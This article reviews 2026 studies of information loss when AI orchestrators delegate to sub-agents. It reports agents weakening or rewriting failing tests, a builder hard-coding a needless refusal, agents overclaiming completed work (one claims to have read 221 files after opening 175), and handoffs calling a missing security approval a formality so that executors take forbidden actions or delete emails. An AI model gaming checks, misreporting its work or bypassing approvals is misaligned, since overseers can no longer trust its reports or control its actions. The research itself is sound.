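The list helped, and a more accurate one would have helped more. But even with a correct list, the model scored well below its score on the plain final request, perhaps because the old conversation was still in its context. A sub-agent with a fresh context window might avoid this problem if its brief contained only the current requirements, though the researchers didn't test that, and the orchestrator would still have to identify those requirements correctly.

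The format of the list may not matter much. In a second run, a plain recap that used the same number of model calls scored 0.441 and StateForge scored 0.428, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The user can also provide the recap. In a separate test with 100 simulated errands such as deliveries and travel bookings, changing requirements lowered the average score from 0.697 to 0.594. When the user repeated the complete final request at the end, the average was 0.720.

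### A field name that never reached the coder

Once the builder knows what the user wants, it may still have to tell whoever writes the code. In AppSci-Agent, the coding sub-agent sees only the orchestrator's brief. Most of what gets lost in this handoff is hard to count, but Srivastava and colleagues could trace one detail exactly. Attached documents reach the finished agent in a field called `file_data`. The orchestrator's instructions include that name, and an agent that looks for the document under another name won't find it.

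In one contract-review build, the orchestrator, Opus 4.8, wrote a brief that mentioned optional files and added, "The document text is whatever is in the input". The sub-agent wrote code that looked for fields called `content`, `data` and `b64`, so the finished agent never saw the contract it was supposed to review, and it scored 0.37. In another build, the brief told the sub-agent to decode the "file data", and the resulting agent scored 0.50.

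In 29 of 292 builds, or about 10%, the orchestrator had the field name but left it out of every brief. The name mattered in only three of the seven tasks, where the rate was 23%. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never did this. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each did it in 4 of 18 builds, and the weakest model, GPT-OSS-120B, in 8 of 18. Contract-review agents built without the name scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others. Weaker models left the name out more often, so some of that gap probably has other causes.

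Claude Code and Codex had no such failures in 54 builds, because the agent that wrote the code could read the specification itself. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give their sub-agent the specification as a file. This would protect exact names, which the orchestrator doesn't need to reword, but it wouldn't supply facts the orchestrator never obtained. In 25 other builds, the agent returned its answers in the wrong form, and in 19 of those the builder had never asked the user which form was required.

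### Tests that share the builder's mistakes

In AppSci-Agent, the builder could also create its own test cases and scoring rules, then revise its agent until the score stopped rising or the budget ran out. In 86 of 132 builds (65%), the agent scored at least 99% on these tests. In 26 of those, it did so on the first attempt, which left the builder nothing to improve. The tests had a median of only 7.5 cases and were far easier than the held-out tests.

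Srivastava and colleagues then compared the two kinds of score as Opus 4.8 revised its agents. In the 13 builds they analysed, the average score on its own tests rose by 16.9 points, while the held-out score rose by 3.2. The self-written tests had some value, since the two scores moved in the same direction in 10 of the 11 revisions where both changed. But in another six of the 24 revisions, the builder's score rose and the held-out score didn't move. Overall, the researchers detected no benefit from telling builders to test and improve their agents, although with three builds for each condition they could have missed a fairly large one.

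GPT-5.5 wrote five tests for the bank agent it built, and one of them relied on a wrong assumption. GPT-5.5 assumed that the agent couldn't look up customers by name or email address, although tools for both existed, so the test rewarded the agent for refusing to do so and demanding a customer number. During revision, GPT-5.5 wrote this refusal into the agent's code, and the score on its own tests rose from 0.785 to 1.0. In one held-out trial, the agent succeeded in 5 of 97 conversations. The refusal appeared in some of the failures but can't explain all of them.

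A builder can also understand a requirement but fail to make it workable. In another build for the bank, Opus 4.8 learned about the tools for identifying customers. Its instructions for the agent described how to verify customers and which actions customers had to take themselves, but it left out two tools the agent needed. In one conversation, the agent verified the customer and recognised the type of dispute, but could not look up the transaction and passed the customer on without filing anything. The builder had tested the agent with only two sample messages, neither of which required it to finish a transaction.

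Shi and colleagues describe a similar gap in a retail task. The builder, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, asked the client about two details and got answers to both. After 18 minutes, its agent passed all ten of the builder's own tests, and the builder submitted it. The agent passed 59.7% of the held-out conversations, compared with 85.8% for the reference agent. The client and builder had never discussed most of the 19 facts that only the client knew.

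In other runs, the builder changed a test that its agent had failed. Kimi K3 weakened failing checks in six of its builds. One builder couldn't find a presentation that the records mentioned, so it invented the missing rule, wrote it into a test and adjusted the agent until the agent passed. None of this could raise the held-out score, but a client who saw only the builder's test results would have had no warning.

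Tests from someone else would be less likely to reflect the builder's misunderstandings. Several participants in Srivastava and colleagues' study complained that they had no sample cases with known answers, and a client might be able to supply a few. But clients can also make testing worse. In a separate set of trials, the simulated user suggested skipping the tests and trusting the agent if it ran. The builders went along with this in all six cases the researchers could score.

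## Requests altered on the way out and errors lost on the way back

An orchestrator normally gets a sub-agent's final answer without the searches and errors behind it, so it has to rely on the sub-agent to report those accurately. The sub-agent has to rely on the orchestrator as well, since it sees the request only through the brief.

When the orchestrator writes a request, it can omit something, such as the field name that Srivastava and colleagues traced, or add a wrong detail. The sub-agent's reply can also leave out a failed search, a doubt or the source of its answer.

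### Four sets of simple questions

*Lost in Delegation*, a November 2026 study from Bochum, Germany, looked for both losses in questions that need almost no planning. Each question asks for a few unrelated facts: the publication years of five books, the ages of a year's Nobel Prize winners in one field, the growth rates of four economies, or the launch years of four products. One version of each question covers facts from 2014 to 2021, which the models could have learned in training. The other covers 2025 and 2026, after the models' training data end.

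The researchers tested four models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B. Each model answered alone without tools, alone with web search, and as an orchestrator with sub-agents. The orchestrator had to pass every item to a sub-agent under forced delegation, but under optional delegation it could answer an item itself if it judged that it had the answer. Only the sub-agents could search the web. They ran on the same model as the orchestrator, started with only the brief, and returned only a final answer. The table shows the average share of items answered correctly in each set-up.

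| Set-up | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| One agent without tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| One agent with web search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Delegation made little difference on older facts but lowered scores by 9 to 11 points on newer ones. The orchestrator could call two sub-agents for each item, and each could search twice, so a team had up to twice as many searches as a single agent. A shortage of searches therefore can't explain the drop. Optional delegation had another weakness, because the orchestrators answered 21% of items from memory. GPT-OSS-120B dated the novel *The Room on Rue Amélie* to 2021 from memory, but found the correct year, 2018, when it had to delegate.

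The averages hide large differences between models. On growth rates for 2025, GPT-5 scored 0.89 alone, 0.43 with optional delegation and 0.35 with forced delegation. But Qwen3-30B gained from forced delegation in six of eight conditions, by up to 25 points. It searched less than the other models, so forced delegation may have made it look things up. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in data analysis, where an orchestrator helped most when the single agent tended to answer without investigating. However, forcing the single agent to act recovered only 7% to 37% of that gain, so lack of effort is at most part of the explanation.

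The study's questions were much simpler than most work people delegate, and the facts in them did not depend on each other. The study can't show how delegation affects a long project, or what happens when a strong orchestrator uses cheaper sub-agents. Its models are no longer the newest, and its orchestrators had only a few sentences of instructions, without the rules for briefs that Anthropic added to its research system. But the simple questions make the result more worrying in one respect, because each brief contained so little to get wrong.

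### A book that became a song

One question was about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, the orchestrator, instead asked its sub-agent for the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron. The sub-agent replied 2015, which is the correct year for the song but doesn't answer the original question. Checking the answer against the brief would not have revealed the mistake, because GPT-5 had introduced it when writing the brief.

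The original request was partly the cause, because the question printed in the paper asks for "the release year for each of the following" and lists titles without saying that they are books. GPT-5 could have learned about the song in training but not about the novel. A single agent faced the same ambiguity, but it could notice a new novel in its search results and reconsider. The orchestrators were also told to make each subtask "self-contained", which may have encouraged them to resolve ambiguities by guessing.

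Such additions were common. Under forced delegation, GPT-5 named a medium, such as a novel or a film, in up to 98% of its briefs about older books. The next table shows how often the added medium was right. Each cell gives the figure for older books first, then the figure for newer ones. Single-agent figures are for the agent's first web search, and a dash means there is no figure.

| Model | Single agent | Forced delegation | Optional delegation |
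|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91%, 63% | 93%, 6% | 76%, 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58%, 28% | 58%, 21% | 51%, 16% |
| Qwen3-30B | 82%, – | 69%, 22% | 81%, 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99%, 0% | 64%, 0% | 70%, 0% |

When an orchestrator added an author to a brief about a newer book, the name was always wrong, though GPT-5 added authors much less often for newer books than for older ones. The percentages cover only requests with an added detail, so some of the zeros may be based on very few cases.

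A single agent can recover from a wrong guess. When Claude worked alone, every medium it added to its first searches for newer books was wrong, yet it got 90% of those books right, compared with about 80% when it delegated. An agent that guesses wrongly in its own search can read the results and try again, whereas a sub-agent receives the guess as part of its task.

Sub-agents don't always correct a mistaken brief when their search results contradict it. *The Calamity Club* is a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, but GPT-5 wrote a brief requesting the most notable film or short film with exactly that title. The novel appeared three times in the sub-agent's search results, but the sub-agent guessed 1913 and the orchestrator adopted that answer.

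Banning added details would also do harm. One orchestrator helped its sub-agent find the right book by adding that Kristen Ashley wrote *Sebring*. But a model's correct knowledge and its wrong guesses look the same in a brief.

A sub-agent may be misled by a guess even when the guess is marked as one. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li et al., 2026) describes a sub-agent that asked for help finding an article about AI writing tools. The orchestrator replied that the official website was "likely" academic-writing.org. The sub-agent searched there and found a service that sells essays written by people, and the run timed out without an answer.

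A sub-agent can also misread a brief. *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long, repetitive computer tasks, records one that read its instruction as only a request to upload a receipt. Results on that benchmark got worse when an orchestrator split the work. Giving the agents a human demonstration to follow helped, but in some cases they still did worse than a single agent with no demonstration.

### Failed searches that the orchestrator doesn't see

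Many websites block automated visitors with a 403 error. In *Lost in Delegation*, this happened on 13% of page visits by single agents, 17% under forced delegation and 20% under optional delegation. On items where this happened, single agents still answered about 73% correctly, compared with 54% under forced and 52% under optional delegation. The gap was smaller on items where a page opened but contained no usable text, with single agents at 60%, forced delegation at 50% and optional delegation at 45%.

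The researchers suggest that a single agent can recover because it sees which page failed and can try somewhere else. An orchestrator sees only the answer its sub-agent returns. In the run where no sub-agent reported the blocked page, the orchestrator itself had told its sub-agents to use the World Bank's website, but it had no sign that this was a mistake. The percentages don't prove that hidden errors caused the whole gap, though, because the blocked pages may have concerned different items in each set-up, and delegation did worse on newer facts in general.

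As a remedy, the researchers told sub-agents to report every page they couldn't open. With this instruction, GPT-5's score on the growth-rate questions rose from 0.35 to 0.44 under forced delegation and from 0.43 to 0.51 under optional delegation, still far below its 0.89 as a single agent. GPT-OSS-120B's scores fell from 0.73 to 0.64 and from 0.70 to 0.62, respectively. The set has only 30 questions, so chance could account for changes of this size in either direction.

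Orchestrators also sometimes discarded correct answers. One of GPT-OSS-120B's sub-agents correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator had the year as 2022 and wrote, "Subagent is wrong." Orchestrators openly contradicted a correct answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. More often, they delegated the same task again, which happened after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about newer ones. GPT-5 repeated up to 54% of its tasks in one set.

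A second opinion can be worth having, since the orchestrator couldn't know that the first answer was correct. But if the answer is only a year, the orchestrator has no way to judge it and can only ask for another year. If the mistake is in the brief, the second sub-agent will probably repeat it, just as two sub-agents that look up the Lord Huron song will both answer 2015.

### Reports that claim too much

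A report can also describe work that the agent didn't do or didn't finish. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified false or misleading claims in coding agents' reports and found that 235 of them, or 69.3%, overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It was meant to update a change request that tracked a contributor's separate copy of the project, but it had uploaded the result to the main repository. The study covers coding agents in general, not only sub-agents, but an orchestrator that received this report would have had little reason to check further.

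Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked newer models to review large folders of documents or code, then compared each model's report with a record of the files it had opened. They counted a file as opened if the model saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. Claude Opus 5 once claimed to have read all 221 files in a payments program, "not a sample", after opening 175. Its report missed a fault that the researchers had planted in one of the other 46.

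The same study shows how delegation affects such reports. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI carried out 600 reviews without sub-agents and 600 in which they had to use them.

| | Without sub-agents | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted faults reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Reviews that missed at least one file | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among those incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

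A report counted as misleading if it described an incomplete review as complete or didn't mention the gap. With sub-agents, far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the number of misleading reports fell from about 276 to 183. But when a team missed a file, its report was even less likely to disclose it.

Smyth and colleagues measured only the final report to the user, so a sub-agent may have hidden the gap, or the orchestrator may have dropped a sub-agent's warning when it combined the results. In its documentation for Opus 5, which the study quotes, Anthropic acknowledges the related weakness that the model can relay sub-agents' claims to users "without verifying them".

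Warnings about a source can disappear in the same way. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) found that weaker sub-agents' summaries mentioned a warning sign in only 96 of 180 cases. A strong model that read the source directly always noticed the sign, and sub-agents as strong as the orchestrator caused almost no harm.

An accurate report can still hide how uncertain the sub-agent was. If one sub-agent finds a book's date in the publisher's catalogue, and another finds two conflicting dates and picks one, both may return "2016". In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that an answer stated without its uncertainty makes an uncertain decision look reliable to the next agent. In their small experiments, models were less overconfident when the answer came with a signal of the earlier uncertainty.

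Their paper mainly argues for a position, and its preferred remedy is to pass on part of the first model's internal state. Most people who use commercial models can't do that. They can ask for a confidence score, but a single number doesn't show whether the problem is an ambiguous title or a poor source, so the orchestrator can't use it to decide what to check.

### Passing on the original words

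If rewording causes errors, the simplest remedy is to reword less. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures* (Fu-Hinthorn, 2025) describes how LangChain, which makes software for building agents, tested this on sub-agents' replies. GPT-4o handled 100 customer-service tasks for a shop. In one arrangement, only the orchestrator could write to the customer, so it put every sub-agent's reply into its own words. Most of that arrangement's problems came from this step. LangChain then gave the orchestrator a tool for forwarding a reply unchanged, which reduced the errors.

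Forwarding and other changes, such as hiding the orchestrator's routing messages from the sub-agents, together raised the score by nearly 50%. Fu-Hinthorn gives no separate figure for forwarding. The company was also testing its own software, with an old model, and each task needed only one sub-agent. An orchestrator that has to combine five reports can't just forward them all, although it can quote the parts that matter.

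None of these studies tests the same remedy on the way out, by comparing briefs that quote the person with briefs that paraphrase. The case for it rests on the kinds of mistake they found. For the question about *The Night We Met*, an orchestrator could have written:

> The user wrote: "Determine the release year for each of the following." *The Night We Met* is one of five titles, and the others are below. I know of a song with this name, but I haven't checked whether the user means it. Report what the title refers to, the year, and the page where you found it. If there is more than one possibility, list them all.

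In this invented example, quoting the user doesn't settle whether the title is a book, because the user didn't say. But the quotation lets the sub-agent see that the question is still open, and it includes the other titles, a clue missing from the original brief. The orchestrator can still add what it knows, as long as the sub-agent can tell which words came from the user.

Quoting the request is safer than copying the whole conversation. Hu (2026) found in *The Delegation Danger Band* that a full copy harmed some smaller models because it could include conclusions the orchestrator had since abandoned. A sub-agent might act on one of these even when it had evidence for the right answer. A person's own words can also include information that a particular sub-agent shouldn't have, or go out of date, as in the conversations where simulated users withdrew requests, so the orchestrator still has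 to choose which words to quote.

### Returning sources and asking for help sooner

A source lets the orchestrator check a sub-agent's answer, just as a quotation lets the sub-agent check the request. If the answer "2015" had come with a link to a page about a Lord Huron song, an orchestrator that recognised the list as a list of books could have seen the mismatch. *The Harness Effect* (2026) describes a system whose sub-agents return a summary of limited length, with the citations carried separately, so the orchestrator doesn't have to read everything they read. Delegation in that system was reliable only with the two strongest models tested, which scored 0.86 and 0.85, while the fastest, cheapest group scored between 0.42 and 0.45. These scores cover delegation as a whole and don't show how much the citations helped.

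Sources come too late if the sub-agent has already used up its budget on a dead end. Feng and colleagues' system, POrchestra, therefore lets a sub-agent pause at any point and write to the orchestrator. The sub-agent reports its progress, what it needs and the evidence for its request. The orchestrator can then change the task, supply information or add a tool, and the sub-agent continues with its history intact.

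In one example, a sub-agent had to find Greenland's 2020 population as Wikipedia gave it on 1 January 2021. More than 20 attempts with web search and page reading kept returning later figures, so the sub-agent asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator gave it a tool for running code and an example of how to request old versions, and the next step produced the figure, 56,081.

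On GAIA2, a test of errands in which new messages and events arrive during the work, POrchestra succeeded 55.5% of the time with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the sub-agent model. A single agent using that model succeeded 44.5% of the time, and AOrchestra, which can change course only after a sub-agent finishes, 43.0%. POrchestra's lead was only one to three percentage points on web research and programming tasks, where less changes along the way. The researchers were testing their own system, but the results suggest that a report of failure is more useful while the sub-agent can still act on the reply.

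The same feature repaired an omission. An orchestrator was trying to save all the loft apartments in the postal code with the least property crime. It had already looked up 18 postal codes. It told a sub-agent to check the other 12 and find the lowest rate overall, but left out the first 18 results. The lowest rate the sub-agent found was 12.17, but it couldn't compare this with the missing rates, so it asked for them. One of them was 3.44, and the sub-agent saved the right apartment.

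That worked because the brief mentioned a comparison the sub-agent couldn't make. The sub-agent that looked up the Lord Huron song had no reason to ask, because it had everything it needed to answer its brief.

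## Requirements that weaken into advice

The sub-agent that looked for the loft apartment could tell that its brief was incomplete, but an agent gets no such clue when a requirement has been weakened into advice. The brief still mentions the requirement, so nothing seems to be missing, even though the agent no longer has to meet it before acting.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, describe a company that must send out a redacted summary about a vendor before a deadline. The summary contains details of controls that are not public, so it needs a security review first, and nobody has approved it. A reviewing agent marks the missing approval as a reason to stop. The model that writes the handoff then calls the approval "a formality that will be completed after" and adds that it should not block the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing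 and asks to send the summary anyway.

A search for "security review" would find the phrase in that handoff. The handoff still noted that approval was missing, but it no longer stated that nobody could send the summary yet.

### The four fields of a blocker

Sun and colleagues describe a blocker with four fields. The table gives these fields for the vendor summary and for the shop owner's condition about the tax rate.

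| Field | Vendor summary | Shop owner's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not send | Do not publish |
| Unmet condition | Security approval is missing | The accountant has not confirmed the tax rate |
| Responsible authority | The security reviewers | The accountant |
| Permitted fallback | Request approval | Save the new pages as drafts |

A brief that says to "check the tax rate where possible" mentions tax but leaves out all four fields. A complete version is only slightly longer: "Don't publish until the accountant confirms the tax rate. Until then, save the pages as drafts." The shop owner never mentioned drafts, so the orchestrator would have to ask her about that fallback or work it out itself.

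### How the experiment weakened them

The experiment used invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data, changing an audit log or making an exception to a policy. Each task had one blocker and a fixed list of possible actions, some of which were forbidden until someone resolved the blocker. One model read the full record and identified the blocker. A separate model call wrote the handoff, and another, the executor, chose an action. The executor saw the goal, the handoff and any notes about deadlines or other pressures, but not the full policy.

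In all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, the first model identified the blocker correctly and the permissions stayed the same, so neither a missed blocker nor a new approval can explain the results. In 336 control runs, the handoff passed the blocker on directly. The blocker survived every time, and no executor chose a forbidden action.

The other runs changed the blocker in five ways. The table gives the main version of each, plus a gentler kind of compression.

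| Change | What can happen to the blocker | Handoffs that weakened it | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression over several steps | A summary drops the detail that approval for one ticket doesn't cover a copy of it | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compression that keeps the fields | The summary is shorter but keeps its structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Absorption into a plan | Sharing is already planned, so redacting the document seems to be enough preparation | 65.3% | 29.2% |
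| Convergence | Repeated assurances of low risk make an objection look like a minority view | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Deferral to another owner | An unnamed person is supposed to check the approval later | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Precedent | Approval of an earlier, similar case replaces approval of this one | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Other versions of the plan, convergence, and deferral conditions weakened about a third of handoffs and led to forbidden actions in 25% to 31% of runs.

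Deferral weakened fewer handoffs than compression over several steps, but it led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions. This may be because compression mostly removes information, while deferral can give the agent a reason to go ahead. In one deferral example, an old note in the agent's memory looked like authorisation, and the handoff left nobody in particular responsible for checking it.

A smaller comparison of summaries shows that blockers can weaken before executors start choosing forbidden actions. Light summaries weakened 25% of blockers without causing any forbidden actions. Ordinary handoffs weakened all of them, and executors chose a forbidden action in 54.2% of those runs. With heavier compression, that figure rose to about 80%. The heavier versions also added more simulated steps and more talk of agreement about delivery, so shortening alone may not have caused the rise.

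### Repairing the handoff or checking the action

Sun and colleagues then tested two remedies on the same 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged. They ran each handoff through two versions of the executor, which gave 128 runs for each remedy.

| Remedy | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden actions | Handoffs still damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% | 95.3% |
| Restore all four fields | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
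| Tell the executor to check for visible authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |

The repair also replaced the recommended action with the safe fallback, so the executor might have just followed the new recommendation. But when the researchers restored everything except the fallback, leaving the original recommendation in place, the executor still took no forbidden actions.

Separate runs restored one field at a time. Adding only the unmet condition reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to 73.4%, while adding only the stop status reduced them to zero. An orchestrator that repeats "approval is missing" in its brief may therefore prevent few forbidden actions unless it also says that the agent must not act. But an agent told only to stop doesn't know what would allow it to continue or whom to ask.

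The authorisation check was almost as effective at preventing forbidden actions, and three stricter versions prevented all of them. None of these checks changed the handoff. If the executor asked for approval and then passed the same document to a colleague without a check, the colleague would still read that the approval was a formality. A company that counted only forbidden actions would see them almost disappear and might conclude that its handoffs were sound.

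### How far the percentages apply

Sun and colleagues gave the executor unusual instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and any caveat as non-blocking. An executor that sent the summary after the handoff had called the approval a formality was largely doing as it was told. The 60.8% figure is therefore weak evidence about agents that question their instructions, or about systems that physically prevent an unapproved action. A simple instruction to check for authorisation succeeded, which also suggests that the result depends on what the executor is told.

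Those instructions can't explain the damage to the handoffs, which happened before the executor read anything. But the researchers also created the conditions for each kind of damage, for example by placing a plan before the blocker or repeating that the risk was low. The 76.7% rate applies under those conditions, and nobody knows how often they occur in everyday handoffs. For the compression "over several steps", one model simulated the whole chain of agents in a single response.

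The results also depend heavily on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ran with and without extended reasoning, accounted for about 80% of the forbidden actions in the main experiment. GPT-5.4 Mini never chose a forbidden action, although it weakened the blocker in 22.7% of its runs. In a smaller experiment with other models, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning weakened the blocker in only 2 of 68 runs. The study did not include the strongest models of autumn 2026.

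The program that scored the handoffs relied partly on the generating model's description of its own output. As a check, five other models judged 240 handoffs without information about how each was produced. Their majority verdict on whether the blocker still worked matched the program's in 93% of clear cases. On whether the handoff still named the responsible authority, they agreed with the program in only 65% of cases.

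### Rules lost when an agent summarises its own work

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss in an agent that was not told to ignore caveats. When an agent summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary, it in effect writes a handoff to itself. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B to suggest emails to delete from an inbox, but told it, "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the summary. Afterwards, the simulated user sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

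In 28 of those 30 sessions, the summary had dropped the rule. In one of them, it had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. When the user repeated the rule in the first message after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. The agent then had the rule in the user's own words, but the rule conflicted with a summary that described a different task.

The agent in this experiment was an older open model. In a broader test, Wang and colleagues placed rules of this kind in long conversations and found that the summarising methods kept only 17% of them on average. GPT-5.4 Mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the kind of conversation. In one set of tool-using sessions, about 90% of the rules survived when the conversation was 10,000 tokens long, and fewer survived as it approached 100,000.

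One remedy is to extract the user's rules separately and attach them to the summary. This kept more than 90% of the rules, and the model then made the permitted choice in 93% to 96% of test questions. Asking the summarising model to preserve the rules also helped, but it still kept fewer than 40% of them in ordinary chat conversations.

### Constraint drift

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats such cases as examples of a broader problem, "constraint drift", in which a safety rule loses practical force as agents summarise, delegate, use tools and pursue a goal. A rule has force when it is available when the agent acts, applies to the authority under which the agent acts, can be checked against the action's effects, and leaves enough evidence for someone to reconstruct the decision.

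They identify five places where a rule can lose force, with examples from programming:

- In memory, "do not delete outside auth", a rule protecting everything beyond the login code, becomes "clean up irrelevant files".
- In delegation, permission to inspect a system grows into permission to change it.
- In communication, a secret access key ends up in a message between agents.
- In record-keeping, the log shows that an agent deleted a file but not why it was allowed to.
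- In the pursuit of success, an agent deletes a failing test and reports that all the tests pass.

The list also includes problems other than weakened wording. An agent can delete a failing test even when its instructions still explicitly forbid doing so, and better briefs won't fix that.

Li and colleagues propose moving important rules from the agents' prose into a separate program. It would store each rule with its scope, version and expiry date, and check critical actions against the current version before they happen. If an agent tried to delete a protected test, the program would block the deletion, even if the latest summary had left out the rule. They accept that an instruction like "be careful with this data" is too vague to check this way, and that checking every small step would be too slow. They would reserve the checks for actions such as deleting files or sending information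 outside the company.

Their experiment covers only part of this proposal. They took 4,979 records of agent runs from AgentLeak, a test of privacy leaks, and calculated what different filters would have caught. A filter on final answers cut leaks there from 27.2% to 2.9% but left private information in 68.8% of the records' messages between agents. Checking the messages as well reduced that figure to 3.3%. The agents weren't running, so they couldn't react to a blocked message, and the experiment didn't test whether rules weaken during delegation. As with the authorisation check, though, a good final result hid an earlier failure.

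### Losses along a chain of agents

When sub-agents start their own sub-agents, a requirement may pass through several briefs. A simple formula gives the total loss if each handoff loses the same share:

1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ,

where *e* is the loss at each handoff and *k* is the number of handoffs. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use it to describe how a person's intent fades along a chain. If *e* is 0.03, then 97% survives the first handoff, 97% of that survives the second, and so on. After five handoffs 85.9% is left, a loss of 14.1%. After ten, the loss is 26.3%.

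The formula is a useful reminder that small losses add up, but its result is easy to misread. Darapaneni and colleagues define 1 − *e* as the probability that a handoff preserves the person's intent, so 14.1% is the chance that at least one of the five handoffs fails to preserve it, but they describe it as the share of intent lost. For the shop owner, a 14% chance of losing the accountant's condition could mean that wrong prices go online, while a brief that loses 14% of its details may lose nothing important.

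The 3% is also only an illustration. Darapaneni and colleagues call the formula a conceptual model and list how such losses compound in real chains as an open question. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) tries to estimate the loss from records of real runs in which other researchers had labelled the failures. In ChatDev, the simulated software company, 62.1% of runs contained some misunderstanding between agents, and the median run had 14 handoffs. Solving the formula for *e* with these figures gives about 6.7%. The paper's estimate for a single brief is about 6%.

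The paper acknowledges two opposing biases in that estimate. Runs that go wrong tend to loop and so contain more handoffs, which makes each handoff look safer than it was. The method also makes handoffs look riskier than they were by counting a misunderstood task as a total loss, although the sub-agent usually returns something useful.

The formula assumes that every handoff carries the same risk, so a better estimate of *e* wouldn't fix it. In the experiment on blockers, the risk was zero when the handoff passed the blocker on directly and 76.7% when it deferred the approval to someone else. A single rewrite can also destroy most of a text, as happened to the Dynamic Cheatsheet notes.

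The formula also treats each loss as independent of the others. But once one agent has called an approval a formality, the next has no reason to turn it back into a requirement, and it may build a schedule that assumes approval will come. The formula has no term for recovery, though a later agent can repair a loss if it has access to the original request. A handoff may even do no harm. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), which models the trade-off between long contexts and summaries, has to assume that a summary is harmful because its definition of the loss doesn't require the summary to be.

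### What happens when models keep rewriting

Experiments show that repeated rewriting causes uneven losses. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then paraphrase their own output, up to five times. In one example, a report gave a lung disease as one possible explanation for what the scan showed, but a single paraphrase by the small model Qwen3 8B presented the disease as the definite explanation.

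With the scientific sentences, most of the change in certainty came with the first rewrite, and later ones added little. With the radiology sentences, the change kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them sound more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. A single value of *e* can't describe both patterns. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many words expressing uncertainty, which may have given the models more to remove, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

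These changes went the opposite way from the vendor case, since a doubtful diagnosis became firmer and a firm requirement became softer. Both changes removed a reason to wait. Telling the models to preserve the original certainty, along with two other precautions, reduced the share of distorted scientific paraphrases only from 50.6% to 40.1%. Another model judged how certain each text was. Its judgments were closer to the average human judgment than a typical person's were, but people often disagreed with each other about these sentences.

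*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested much longer chains, in which models repeatedly rephrased 30 news articles with instructions to keep the full meaning. The texts drifted steadily from the originals, and drifted faster when different models took turns. The gap was widest after 100 rewrites, many more than any normal chain of delegation would involve.

Besides rewriting, agents also learn as they work. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied this with 56 small games whose rules the player has to discover. In one, lamps show how to set two dials, and pressing a button starts a countdown that ends the game if the player takes too long. Eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. That was enough space, because the designers had fitted each game's complete rules into it.

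On average, the eighth agent in a chain did about as well as a single agent with full memory did after four rounds, or after fewer rounds with some models. To find out why, Liu varied what each agent received and what the writer of each note could read. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average score out of five in the later rounds, on the ten games where its chains lost most.

| Arrangement | Score |
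|---|---|
| One agent plays every round and remembers them all | 4.24 |
| A new agent each round, with the full record of earlier rounds | 4.29 |
| A new agent each round, with a note written from the full record | 3.47 |
| A new agent each round, with a note written from the last note and one round | 1.65 |

Changing the agent did not lower the score. Shortening the record to 300 characters did, but most of the drop came from writing each summary from the previous summary. Choosing the ten worst games exaggerates the effect. Across all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3.77 with ordinary notes, 4.16 with notes written from the full record and 4.41 when one agent played throughout.

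The formula leaves out what each agent learns from its own round. When GPT-6.1 Sol stated a rule correctly in one note, the next note also had it right 89% of the time. With an *e* of 11%, the formula predicts that 44% of those rules would be gone after five handoffs. Because of that learning, the share of rules the notes stated correctly rose from 30% to 50%. But a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time, and a wrong one was repeated more often than it was corrected.

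These agents had to discover their rules, whereas the shop owner stated hers at the start. A stated rule should be easier to pass on, and the 89% figure supports that. But the blockers in the vendor experiment were also stated clearly, and they weakened when the handoff included a deadline, a plan or someone else to take responsibility. Liu's note-writers had nothing to gain by softening a rule.

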